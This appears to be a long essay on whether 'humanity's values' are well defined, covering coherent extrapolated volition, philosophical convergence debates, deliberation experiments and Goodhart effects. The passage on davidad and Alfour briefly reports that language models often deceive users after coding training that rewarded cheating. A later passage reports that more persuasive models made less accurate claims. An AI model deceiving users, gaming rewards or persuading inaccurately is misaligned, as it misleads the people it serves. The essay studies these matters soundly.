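In Arbital's simpler version, the machine should do what people now alive would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and more ability to control or change themselves. It should act only to the extent that most of them would want the same things. This version omits the condition that people had grown up together, so even the two main statements of CEV describe different calculations.

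Where people would not agree, the machine should leave things alone. It would stop a rival AI from turning everyone into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want it stopped, but it would not interfere with pizza toppings. On Arbital's account, if an extrapolation found no agreement even about the paperclips, the programmers must have picked a silly way to construe what people want. This is reasonable because we already have good reason to expect agreement about the paperclips. It is less helpful with Large and Steady, where we had no such reason. Repeated repairs are also risky because, according to Arbital, if a project needed a dozen attempts, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden.

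The paper also argues that people with opposed values can accept CEV as a procedure. In its example, one physicist believes that an electron's mass is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams and another believes that it is 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴ grams. Neither would want to program an AI with the other's figure or with a compromise, but they could agree to let the AI work out the mass from the evidence.

The physicists can agree on a method because they think the electron already has a mass to measure. Ana and Ben can't assume that extrapolation would find a single answer, and Arbital describes it as unlikely that everyone's morality comes down to the same question. It replies that nobody knows the results in advance, so Ana has no argument that would persuade Chloe to favor Ana's volition over Ben's. Extrapolating everyone is the obvious option for them to agree on.

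Yudkowsky makes a similar point by imagining a team of cautious al-Qaeda programmers who ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew building a superintelligence. They couldn't expect him to follow the Quran, so they would tell him not to trust his present opinions and to include everyone in the extrapolation, and he would give them the same advice. This is a good argument for CEV as a settlement between people who fear one another, but it does not show that the settlement is what humanity valued all along.

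### A veto for the contributors

Arbital also considers the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose that, on any reasonable extrapolation, 90 percent of people would want a world in which they had rights themselves but could create artificial people and hurt them. Suppose also that they wanted this so much that the other 10 percent could not outbid them even in a parliament. In 2004 Yudkowsky called a similar case, with a selfish 80 percent, a real possibility. He refused to add rules to prevent it, because choosing the result in advance would defeat the purpose. He would allow at most an off switch, perhaps held by a "Last Judge" who could look at the outcome and stop the machine but not alter its plans.

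Arbital suggests a staged veto instead:

1. The machine extrapolates everyone.
2. It extrapolates only those who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and finds out whether they would accept the result. They can't amend it. If they would accept it, the machine goes ahead.
3. If they would reject it, the machine extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that would disregard other people if it had unchecked power.
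4. The machine checks the new result with the extrapolated contributors. If they would reject this one too, it shuts down safely.

The contributors judge only whether a result is too horrible to allow, not whether they would like the next stage better. The machine also removes any concern about the veto from the people it extrapolates, so that they don't adjust their wishes to avoid a veto.

The veto might prevent a catastrophe, but it is strange in a definition of humanity's values, because two identical populations could get different results if different people had paid for the machine. The problem it solves is also unrelated to indeterminacy, since it is clear what the 90 percent would want. Anyone who would veto that outcome cares about something besides what humanity would want.

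### Choices that the definition leaves open

A programmer with a perfect model of every brain and unlimited computing power would still have to make several choices to define what to compute.

One choice is the order of the steps. Suppose Chloe wishes she were less squeamish, but would stop wishing it if she saw how a slaughterhouse works. If the machine adds this knowledge first, she keeps her squeamishness and opposes the slaughterhouse, but if it changes her character first, the same knowledge leaves her unmoved. Both versions of Chloe know the facts and are content with who they are. Yudkowsky recognizes that order matters. He says you have to ask what you would mean by "wiser" if you knew more and thought faster, and then let that version of you define the next step, since you can't simply ask what a wiser you would mean by the word.

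Experience raises a similar difficulty. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an article by Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author, applies several objections by the philosopher Sobel (1994). Perhaps we can judge some lives only by living them, and living one may spoil our judgment of another. A machine could erase a simulated person's memory after each life and restore all the memories at the end, but someone who suddenly remembered a thousand lives might judge them badly or go mad. In a comment on the article, Yudkowsky replies that an experience can change what we want without teaching us anything. Heroin might make him crave more heroin, but that would be no reason to give him any. He would rather have his present values judge the possible experiences. His reply works for heroin, but it is much harder to say whether parenthood teaches people something about their values or only changes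 them.

The article suggests a parliament inside each person, made up of versions of that person who developed along different paths. This parliament would need voting rules and a way to choose its members. If most of the lives a person could lead would drive her mad, choosing members at random would produce a mostly mad parliament. The article adds that CEV can tolerate some imprecision because it is a method for finding out what is good for someone, whereas the theories Sobel criticized try to define what is good. That is a fair defense of CEV as a tool, but it assumes there is something to find, which the critic denies about humanity's values.

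Someone must also decide how far to extrapolate. Yudkowsky's imagined al-Qaeda programmers know that most people aren't Muslims, so they would want the machine to extrapolate a medium distance, by which point they expect everyone to have accepted Islam. People may well favor whichever stopping point they think will help their side. Extrapolating too far is also dangerous. Sobel worried that a perfected version of a person might see the original as we would see ourselves after a severe brain injury, and decide that the original would be better off dead.

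"Grown up farther together" could describe a year of village meetings or a thousand years of history, and people might end up with different values depending on who met whom. Yudkowsky wants to include the social influences that make people nicer, and suggests that the machine might leave out others, such as the most appealing trash television. To choose between them, the machine needs a standard for which influences are good. If that standard comes from the extrapolated people, it depends on how the machine extrapolated them.

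Strength of preference also needs a measure. Yudkowsky counts both stronger emotions and more settled philosophy, but a person can have one without the other; a protester in tears, for example, may not have a settled philosophy. Extrapolation doesn't determine how to weigh the two against each other, how to compare one person's feelings with another's, or whose volitions to include.

Großmann separates three problems: deciding what an AI's target should be, finding out what people want, and keeping up as the target changes. CEV is a promising response to the last two because it corrects people's mistakes and anticipates how their views would develop. The choices above mostly belong to the first problem, and better information about people would not settle them.

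### Letting the procedure improve itself

Yudkowsky's main reply is that the programmers don't have to get these choices right. Their first version only has to work well enough to find out which procedure people would want instead. That procedure could be replaced in the same way, until people would want no further changes.

Whether this removes the programmers' influence depends on where different starting points lead. Suppose the only open choice is how much weight, *w*, the machine gives to strength of preference. At 0 it only counts heads, and at 1 it considers only strength. Imagine that people extrapolated with weight *w* would want the next version to use 0.5*w* + 0.3. The weight then settles at 0.6, whatever the programmers chose. But the choice might instead reinforce itself. A high weight gives more influence to people with intense preferences, who may want it to be higher still.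 If the next weight is 3*w*² − 2*w*³, the starting point decides the outcome:

| Next weight | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5*w* + 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.6 |
| 0.5*w* + 0.3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| 3*w*² − 2*w*³ | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3*w*² − 2*w*³ | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 1 |

Under the self-reinforcing formula, people would approve of whichever weight, 0 or 1, was used to extrapolate them, so their approval can't show which weight is correct.

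Yudkowsky allows that different starting definitions might lead to essentially the same end point, or to several that are each best by their own standards. If there were several, he would accept any that was a good place to live. This is a sensible attitude for someone building a machine, but it means that "what humanity would want" could have several acceptable meanings.

Self-improvement works best on mistakes that every sensible starting point would expose. Any of them would rule out the potted plant, and most would probably correct a programming or factual error. Self-improvement works less well on disagreements about the procedure itself. *The Specification Trap* argues that preferences about how to form our preferences are themselves values, so people will disagree about them too. It adds that philosophers such as Korsgaard, Scanlon and Habermas, who derive morality from some procedure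 of reasoning, disagree radically about what such procedures deliver. People who disagree about outcomes may still agree on a procedure, as they can with voting rules, but they may not agree on how to extrapolate.

We can also compare starting points by how easy they are to undo. Yudkowsky considers giving each person their own extrapolated wish instead of extrapolating humanity collectively. He prefers to start with the collective version because it could later decide to let everyone go their own way, while separate individuals would have no way to change the rules that divided them. This is a good reason that doesn't depend on knowing what people value, but it isn't neutral, because a libertarian may object to any procedure that lets a majority coerce people, even briefly. Yudkowsky admits that if libertarianism is correct, his design is wrong.

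Some recent proposals avoid the problem by setting a more limited goal. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that CEV requires solving the full extrapolation problem. It proposes holding AI to accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, because people need these to achieve almost any goal. CEV's conditions that people "knew more" and "thought faster" already presuppose accuracy and competence, which developers can check today. Beyond these minimum standards, the proposal allows for differences between people. *Positive Alignment* likewise does not assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to one coherent end point.

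A defender of CEV can also accept that there are many ways to extrapolate and rely only on the results they share. If humanity would reject Plague under every sensible way of extrapolating, then it is definitely true that humanity would reject it on reflection. The choice between Large and Steady could also have a definite answer, but only if Ana, Ben and Chloe would come to agree about it, or at least if every sensible way of extrapolating would resolve their disagreement in the same way.

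## Whether reflection would bring people's values together

Philosophers asked what people would value under ideal conditions long before anyone proposed having a machine answer the question. In his 1989 essay *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (1999) defines a value as something "we would be disposed, under ideal conditions, to value". As Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?*, Lewis thought that valuing something means wanting to want it. A gambler who wants to bet but wishes he didn't want to does not value betting. Conditions are ideal when a person has fully imagined what the thing would be like.

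The definition depends on who "we" are. According to Nolan, that may depend on how many people share the same dispositions, and in the extreme case a speaker may be speaking only for himself. Suppose Ana and Ben would still disagree about Large after imagining it as fully as anyone can. If "we" means everybody, Large is not a value. If "we" means people with the speaker's dispositions, Ana can truly call Large a value and Ben can truly deny it without contradicting her. The first reading leaves humanity with only the values that everyone would hold under ideal conditions, while the second gives each group its own values.

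Even if everyone came to hold the same values, those values might not rank every future. Nolan quotes Lewis's conviction that values are diverse and incommensurable, and conflict so deeply that even God could not pursue some without betraying others.

### Smith's fully rational agents

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that nobody has moral reasons at all unless rational people would converge. As Hubin (1999) explains in *Converging on values*, the problem in Smith's title is that moral claims seem both objective and motivating, although motivation depends on each person's desires. Smith's solution appeals to what a fully rational person would want you to do. He didn't regard his approach as a rival to Lewis's. Smith (1989) had earlier described his theory as one about what is right, which would partly derive from a theory of value.

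Sobel's *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999) sets out what Smith meant by full rationality. Fully rational people have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones. They deliberate correctly, which includes imagining their options well and making their desires coherent, and they are not depressed or apathetic. None of these conditions requires anyone to reach a particular conclusion. This matters because we would learn nothing from convergence if we guaranteed it by refusing to call anyone who disagreed with us rational.

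Differences in taste are an obvious difficulty, since no amount of information seems likely to change a preference like Smith's for beer over wine. Smith replied that a person's tastes are part of their circumstances. He could agree that if he liked wine, he would have a reason to go to a bar that sold good wine. Two people with different tastes can therefore converge on what to do in each set of circumstances.

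Sobel thinks this reply works for tastes but not for ideals, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard disliked spinach but was willing to eat it if he came to like it, whereas he wanted not to be cruel even if he came to enjoy cruelty. Full convergence would require people to agree about which of their preferences are ideals, and to have the same ideals. Some people treat fashion as an ideal, and want to dress well even if they stop caring how they look. Ana's preference for Large is probably an ideal too. If a pill could make her indifferent to the size of the future population, she would not think that taking it solved anything.

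Smith's kind of convergence also differs from the kind that "humanity's values" requires. He required fully rational people to want the same things in the first person. By that standard, two people who each want the larger slice of cake for themselves have converged, and so have Ana and Ben when each wants the only dose of medicine for their own child. But they still want different outcomes, and a collective ranking of futures requires people to agree about outcomes.

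Smith's requirement was stricter in another respect, because he needed every possible rational agent to converge, however alien its starting point. Sobel points out that agreement among actual humans would not be enough, since that would be "as if we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters". But "humanity's values" concerns only humans, so a defender of the phrase does not need non-human agents to converge.

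Sobel also rejects Smith's claim that reasons depend on convergence. If Smith were right and a few rational agents disagreed, nobody would have a reason to avoid pain or to choose an ice cream they liked over one that disgusted them. Sobel finds this hard to take seriously, and he seems to be right. If reflection failed to bring Ana's and Ben's values together, each would still have values and reasons to act on them, though they might not share a set of values.

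### Reasons to expect agreement

The most familiar reason to expect convergence is that people make mistakes. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky imagines Bob, who thinks abortion is wrong, and Sally, who thinks it is right. Bob may have a false belief about whether fetuses are aware of the outside world. He may have formed his idea of what a person is while confused about consciousness. His Christian upbringing may also affect how he weighs the arguments, even if he no longer thinks it should. Bob can therefore be wrong about what his own values imply, and correcting these mistakes might bring him closer to Sally.

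Yudkowsky thinks it is extreme to claim that you and another human being have values so different that there is nothing to argue about. Even a psychopath may have something in common with other people if, fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about them. But some psychopaths might refuse the pill, and Yudkowsky accepts that Bob and Sally might turn out to have differences that no argument could resolve. The chance of common ground gives them a good reason to keep talking, but it doesn't establish how often they would resolve their differences.

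Smith thought history provided the missing evidence, because moral arguments tend to win people over and have ended some disputes that once looked permanent. Sobel replies that many of the arguments that produced agreement in the past contained factual and logical errors. They were often addressed to people who were in no position to object, or who already shared the speaker's education and moral vocabulary. To support Smith, we would need cases where very different cultures came to agree because of good arguments rather than force or trickery, and Smith did not supply any.

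Smith also agreed with the philosopher Derek Parfit that ethics without religion is still at a very early stage, so we can't yet predict whether people will come to agree about it as they do about mathematics. This is a fair reason not to give up on convergence. But as Sobel notes, it undermines the appeal to history, because so much past agreement relied on religious belief.

In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that views about slavery, democracy and the position of women have improved over the last few centuries, but they offer several explanations that give us no reason to expect further progress. Liberal values may have spread because of who won particular wars, or because societies that held them tended to do better economically. Countries and groups may also have conformed because doing so made trade easier and conflict less likely. The Mormon Church, for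 example, endorsed polygamy until the American government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

Modern people can also be expected to think that history has moved towards the truth, since it has moved towards what they believe. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some groups won better treatment by protesting and organizing, which chickens and people who don't yet exist cannot do. The trend itself is less clear than it looks, because Jackson and Medvedev found divergence between countries.

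Shared psychology is a better reason for optimism. People everywhere start from much the same emotions and, according to Schwartz and Bardi, a similar ranking of abstract values. If reflection mostly develops what people already care about, similar starting points should often lead to similar conclusions. This argument works better for values such as concern about suffering, which can favor the same outcome whoever holds them, than for agent-relative values such as loyalty.

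People's values could converge even if there are no objective moral facts. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar eyes independently because they faced similar problems and few designs work well. Societies may arrive at some of the same moral rules for similar reasons. A society that cares above all about building pyramids and one that cares above all about planting forests would probably both discover that they achieve more if people keep promises and don't steal. But they would still disagree about what to do with the land. How far values would converge therefore depends on how much of human morality consists of rules that help people achieve different goals, rather than the goals themselves. Ana and Ben's disagreement about population looks more like a disagreement about goals, because neither of them wants a particular population size merely as a means to something they both value.

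### Have language models found a natural concept of the good?

In the last two years, some people have looked for evidence of convergence in language models. David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad and has directed a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, debates the idea with Gabriel Alfour in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026). A natural abstraction is a concept that very different minds would arrive at independently because it explains so much. Davidad compares the good to integration in mathematics, and expects aliens to have learned mostly the same methods for computing integrals as we have.

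He claims that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped what it means to be good. He had doubted such claims since 2016, when systems like AlphaZero showed that a machine could master strategy without any moral understanding. He now theorizes that the most efficient way to become capable in practice is to learn almost all human concepts, including moral ones, and find more coherent versions of them. By analogy, a student who understands calculus can still make mistakes in an exam, but not the same ones as a student who has only memorized examples.

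His evidence comes mostly from his own long conversations with models. He says that question-and-answer tests can't measure the ability at all, and that people with more than a thousand hours of experience can judge a new model in about two hours. He also cites research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to behave badly on one narrow task also behaves badly on many others. He takes this as a sign that models connect different kinds of good and bad behavior through a general concept.

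Alfour objects that models give contradictory moral answers depending on how someone asks, and regularly deceive him. Davidad agrees that they often deceive users, and attributes much of this to training on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. Alfour's more interesting objection is that anyone who spends a thousand hours with a person, a group or a machine starts to adopt its associations and tastes, so the experience that is supposed to make someone a good judge may also bias them. Davidad partly accepts this, and says that if he had cared only about protecting his own judgment, he would have stayed away from language models.

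They also disagree about what we should expect to see if davidad is right. Alfour says that if morality were like integration, we would have a standard definition of it and known solutions to entire classes of moral problems, but people still argue about abortion, euthanasia and prisons. Davidad answers that mathematicians could find the area of a circle many centuries before they had a formal definition of an integral, and he counts the rule of law and rights to life and property as early solutions. Alfour replies that those rights come with so many qualifications that we evidently don't understand them. Davidad also says that people who keep exploring will converge, but Alfour points out that many great thinkers explored all their lives and did not. Davidad agrees that convergence would not happen on a human timescale. He does make a checkable prediction that most confusion about the classic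 moral dilemmas will have dissolved by 2032.

Agreement between language models would be weak evidence for a natural concept of the good, because the models are not independent. They learn from overlapping collections of human writing, and their developers then train them to respond in similar ways. A model could learn a general distinction between kindness and cruelty without learning any way to rank Large against Steady. Emergent misalignment is evidence that models learn such a distinction, but people already widely agree that cruelty is bad.

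In a second conversation, which Vals published as *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, davidad connects his view to coherent extrapolated volition. He expects independent minds to discover the value of compassion and of not coercing others, though not the principle of one person, one vote. He grants that people's values depend on the path they have taken, but expects those paths to converge when extrapolated. Vals objects that humanity is not close to agreeing on how to extrapolate them. Davidad also thinks that a fully coherent result would no longer be recognizably human, and that ethics doesn't rest on human values. If he is right, a machine would have a definite target, but "humanity's values" would be a misleading name for it.

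### Reasons to expect people to drift apart

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much present agreement is about means. Nearly everyone wants good health, for example, because it helps with almost any plan. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can support the same hospitals. But once everyone was healthy and rich, these two would want different things. The first might favor undifferentiated bliss in which people had hardly any preferences left, and the second might consider that a disaster. If each listed improvements to the world in order of priority, the lists could begin with the same items and later have none in common.

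This is a strong objection to anyone who infers from today's agreement that people share fundamental values. It is less persuasive as a general account of morality. Most people care about their children's happiness for its own sake, and many feel the same about friendship or knowledge. People would still agree that such things matter when they became rich, although they might disagree about how much of each they wanted.

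A second argument is that reflection itself could drive people's values apart. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people's values may be similar now because hardly anyone has reflected on them for long. Two people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but they can be very far apart after a hundred miles. Future technology could widen the differences by letting people redesign their own minds or take advice from AI systems with different personalities.

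Whether the walkers separate depends on whether anything draws them back. Suppose we represent two people's views as points on a line, both starting at zero. In each round of reflection, each view moves by a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. After *n* rounds the typical distance between them is √(2*n*), which grows without limit. Now suppose that good arguments also pull each view 1 percent of the way back towards zero in every round, before the random move. The distance then levels off at about 10:

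| Rounds of reflection | Typical distance with no pull | Typical distance with a 1 percent pull |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 9.3 |
| 10,000 | 141.4 | 10.0 |

Even a weak pull makes an enormous difference in the long run, but it is almost impossible to detect after ten rounds. Smith and davidad expect a pull towards a common point, and the walking analogy gives no reason to rule it out. There might also be several such points, in which case reflection would bring some people closer together and move others apart.

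MacAskill and Moorhouse then ask what could make people's values converge. If there are objective moral truths, people might converge on them, but they might seem so strange that nobody wanted to act on them. People might even avoid learning them, as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. Davidad expects that the end point would not be recognizably human, which suggests that this worry is reasonable.

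MacAskill and Moorhouse see little reason for everyone to arrive at exactly the same view if there are no objective moral truths. They describe ethics as having *free parameters*, choices that neither facts nor logic settle. Suppose Ana and Ben both became classical utilitarians and agreed to create as much happiness as possible. They would still need to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that relying on shared human preferences to settle these questions is like expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

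Someone also has to decide how to idealize people's views, including how far to extrapolate them and how much a strong intuition counts against a simple theory. An objectively correct way to idealize would settle these choices, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who reject objective moral truths usually do so for reasons that would also make them doubt that one exists.

Their argument sets a high standard for agreement because they think only a narrow range of futures would capture most of what is valuable. Someone defending a definite answer could tolerate more disagreement if they thought many different futures would be about equally good. The argument also shows at most that we have no strong reason to expect convergence, not that people would diverge. Still, the defender needs a positive reason to expect convergence, and shared psychology is too coarse to settle every free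 parameter.

Many people might not want to follow the conclusions they would reach on reflection anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone who is buying their partner a birthday present, and who suspects that after countless years of ethical thought they would no longer see why their partner's interests deserved special weight. Most people would still buy the present. Humanity's values could be defined by idealized values that people don't want to follow, but it would then be harder to describe the result as what they value.

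### Doing without convergence

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers should stop relying on the idea that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree. They call this idea the *axiom of rational convergence* and find it in Yudkowsky's work and in much other writing about alignment. Most of the group work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity.

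They suspect that the axiom is independent of the rest of AI ethics, as Euclid's parallel axiom is independent of the rest of geometry. If you replace Euclid's axiom with a different one, you get the geometry of a sphere or of a saddle-shaped surface, and each is consistent. They think one can likewise build a consistent approach to AI safety on the assumption that disagreement will last indefinitely.

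The analogy shows that one can reject convergence without contradiction. But a navigator sailing around the world can't choose between flat and spherical geometry for convenience, because the Earth has a shape. Whether people would agree after ideal reflection also seems to have an answer, at least once someone specifies what the reflection involves. Leibo and colleagues recognize this when they say that convergence is something to study empirically. They believe the evidence already shows that disagreements survive more education, information and time to think. However, the studies they cite are of people with ordinary limitations, which the axiom assumes have been removed.

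Their practical proposal, which they call the *appropriateness framework*, doesn't need the axiom to be false. They start from the question of how people with different values can live together, and answer that societies depend on conventions and institutions such as courts, legislatures and traffic laws. A person can accept a judge's ruling because the procedure was legitimate, while still thinking the judge was wrong. The framework applies this approach to AI through four principles:

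- *Contextual grounding.* AI systems should know enough about their situation to behave appropriately in it. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be unacceptable from technical support.
- *Community customization.* Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
- *Continual adaptation.* Systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval as norms change.
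- *Polycentric governance.* Users, developers, platforms and regulators should each have some authority, so that nobody controls everything.

This would be a sensible way to run many AI systems in a divided world, and people could adopt it without first agreeing about ethics. It is harder to apply where communities affect one another. Leibo and colleagues mention a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding. The baker's community and the couple's community have different norms, and the wider society has to choose which norms prevail or find a compromise. Large, Steady and Dwindle raise the same problem for the whole world, because all communities share one global population. For such choices, the framework offers ways to keep negotiating but leaves open what the outcome should be.

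### What happens when people deliberate

Experiments in which people discuss political questions can test some of these ideas on a small scale. In a *deliberative poll*, researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information, and bring them together, usually for a weekend, to talk in moderated groups and question experts. The researchers then repeat the survey.

In 2013 Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean used data from deliberative polls to test whether discussion makes preferences single-peaked, which would prevent majority cycles. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single ordering of the options. With three options and no ties, this is the share who don't rank last the option that the fewest people rank last. In the cycle among the expanders, the all-or-nothing group and the cautious, a third of the people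 rank each option last, so the measure is 67 percent, the lowest possible. In the example of 100 people choosing between X, Y and Z, only 20 rank Y last, so the measure is 80 percent.

List and his co-authors found that the measure tended to rise after deliberation. It rose more on issues that had received little public attention, and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. But people did not generally agree more about which option was best. For example, suppose the all-or-nothing group decides after discussion that a steady population would be better than a large one, and now ranks Dwindle first, Steady second and Large third. Nobody ranks Steady last any more, so the measure rises to 100 percent. Steady now wins two-thirds of the votes against each rival, but the three groups still have three different favorites.

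The result helps anyone who wants to define humanity's values by majority comparison, because deliberation makes one of Arrow's problems less likely. It is weaker evidence that people's values would converge, since people can come to see a question in the same terms and still answer it differently.

Some experiments have brought people's answers closer together. In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues gathered more than 500 registered American voters for a long weekend to discuss five national issues, and compared them with a control group. The participants' views on policy became much less polarized. This is evidence that information and conversation can reduce political disagreement, though the organizers had mixed the groups and balanced the materials.

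Discussion can widen disagreement when people talk only to those who already agree with them. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had groups of liberals in Boulder, Colorado, and groups of conservatives in Colorado Springs discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. People in the same city agreed with one another more afterwards, but the liberals had become more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. If a few hours of conversation can push people in opposite directions depending on whom they talk to, extrapolating their values could do so as well.

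AI can also act as the moderator. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an influential test of a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of small groups in the United Kingdom each wrote an opinion on a public policy question. One model drafted group statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule selected one. The members then criticized the statement and the system revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Participants' views often moved closer together, and results were similar in a representative sample of the British population.

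The language model in that study dates from 2022, so current systems could probably write better statements. But a statement that everyone accepts may leave out the points they disagree on, and the machine needed an aggregation rule to choose between drafts.

A 2025 study gives a reason for caution about any agreement that AI produces. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models in political conversations with almost 77,000 people and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A sufficiently persuasive system might bring everyone to the same view for reasons that have little to do with how well supported it is, which is the problem Sobel saw in Smith's appeal to history.

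These experiments are all much shorter than the reflection that defenders have in mind. A weekend is like the first ten rounds in the table above, when a steady pull towards agreement looks almost the same as random drift. Most of the questions were also about policies, where people disagree partly about facts, so the participants could have moved closer together without changing any fundamental value. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people's present opinions respond to information and to other people than of where ideal reflection would end.

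A more informative experiment would give many groups the same mix of people and the same materials, keep the groups apart, and let them deliberate for months. If the groups reached the same conclusions, that would be some evidence that reflection draws people toward the same values. If each group agreed internally on something different, the agreement would look more like a result of chance, such as who spoke first. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that advanced AI will eventually let each person simulate billions of such reflections, each lasting millions of years and starting from a different point. Ana could then find out first whether her simulated selves agreed with one another about Large, and then whether they agreed with Ben's.

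## What strong optimization does to an indefinite target

If no amount of reflection led Ana and Ben to agree, some questions about "humanity's values" would have no answer. Many useful phrases are indefinite in this way and cause no trouble. Merchants before Newton, for example, could safely say "heavier than" without distinguishing mass from weight. A superintelligence told to serve humanity's values, however, looks for whatever outcome scores highest. That outcome may be far outside ordinary life, where interpretations of the phrase that used to agree lead to different choices.

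### When two measures stop agreeing

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, two of which are easy to confuse. In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus some random error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Some of the tallest will disappoint, but tall players will still tend to be better than short ones.

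In *extremal* Goodhart, options with extreme scores differ from the ordinary options for which the measure tracked the goal. For example, the relationship between height and wind speed changes above a certain boundary in the atmosphere, so a rule learned below that boundary fails above it. *Embedded Agency* notes that this kind of failure is harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply as a system becomes more powerful.

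The same thing can happen between two people's values. Suppose Amir and Cora both want basic goods, such as food and medicine. Amir also wants art, and Cora also wants cathedrals. If *b*, *a* and *c* are the amounts of basic goods, art and cathedrals, their utilities are

Amir: ln(*b*) + *a*  Cora: ln(*b*) + *c*

and they have a budget of *R* units, so *b* + *a* + *c* = *R*. Because of the logarithm, each extra unit of basic goods adds less than the one before. Up to one unit, basic goods are the better purchase for both of them. After that, Amir would spend everything on art and Cora would spend everything on cathedrals.

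| Budget | Amir's utility at his best outcome | Cora's utility at Amir's best outcome | Utility of each under an even compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 0 | 499.7 |

With one unit or less, Amir and Cora want the same thing, so someone who watched them only in poverty might conclude that they had the same values. With 1,000 units, Amir's best outcome is one unit of basic goods and 999 of art, which leaves Cora no better off than when they had one unit. The even compromise puts two units into basic goods and 499 each into art and cathedrals.

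Amir's success neither helps nor harms Cora. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure further is useless for the goal. In the strong form, it is harmful. If Cora disliked art slightly, losing 0.1 per unit, Amir's best outcome would leave her at −99.9. They prove that the form depends on the gap between measure and goal. Harm is more likely when the gap has a long tail, meaning enormous gaps are rare but not negligibly rare.

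### When values level off and when goods can't be divided

Amir and Cora do badly by each other partly because they never tire of art and cathedrals. Suppose instead that each extra unit of a person's favorite good adds less than the one before, so that Amir's utility is ln(*b*) + ln(1 + *a*), or that extra units stop adding anything after the tenth. With a budget of 1,000, the results are as follows, though scores in different rows are not comparable:

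| Value of the favorite good | Best possible for either person | Cora at Amir's best outcome | Each under an even compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never levels off | 999 | 0 | 499.7 |
| Adds less and less | 12.4 | 6.2 | 11.7 |
| Stops after ten units | 16.90 | 6.90 | 16.89 |

The compromise gives each person 50 percent of their best possible score in the first row, 94 percent in the second and 99.9 percent in the third. Generosity also requires less sacrifice. In the third row, giving Cora ten units of cathedrals would lower Amir's utility by about 0.01, so he would do it if he cared about her utility just over a thousandth as much as his own. In the first row, he would have to care about her utility as much as his own before he gave her anything.

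Levelling off helps less if the goods can't be divided. Suppose the machine can provide art or cathedrals but not both, and tosses a fair coin to choose. In the first row, each person's expected utility is 499.5, almost as much as under the compromise, although one of them will get 0. In the third row, each person's expected utility is 11.9, below the 16.89 they could have had by sharing. The choice between Large and Dwindle is similar, since the world can't have both an enormous population and no people.

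### Carlsmith's argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *An even deeper atheism*, asks whether a familiar argument about AI also applies between human beings. It runs as follows:

1. Extreme optimization for slightly wrong values tends to produce a future worth little by the right ones.
2. The usual reason for believing this is extremal Goodhart, which is completely general. It sets no limit on whose values differ or how small the difference is.
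3. People's values differ at least slightly, and may still differ after reflection.
4. So a future that one person optimized without limit would tend to be worth little to anyone else, unless something further separates the human case from the AI case.

Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile because losing one part of it can ruin the rest. A machine that lacked our dislike of boredom might replay a single ideal experience forever, and one that lacked our wish for contact with reality might put everyone into a pleasant simulation. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would be happy with these futures. If they would still be happy with them after reflection, then by Yudkowsky's standard these friends are about as dangerous as an AI that turns the universe into paperclips.

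To support the third step, Carlsmith compares human minds with the AI systems that worry Yudkowsky. Both are untidy collections of drives that have to be made consistent somehow. Failed predictions help correct false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects a person's values, so small initial differences might grow large. For example, classical and negative utilitarians often think alike and even read the same blogs, but the classical utilitarian's ideal is a universe full of bliss, while the negative utilitarian's is an empty one.

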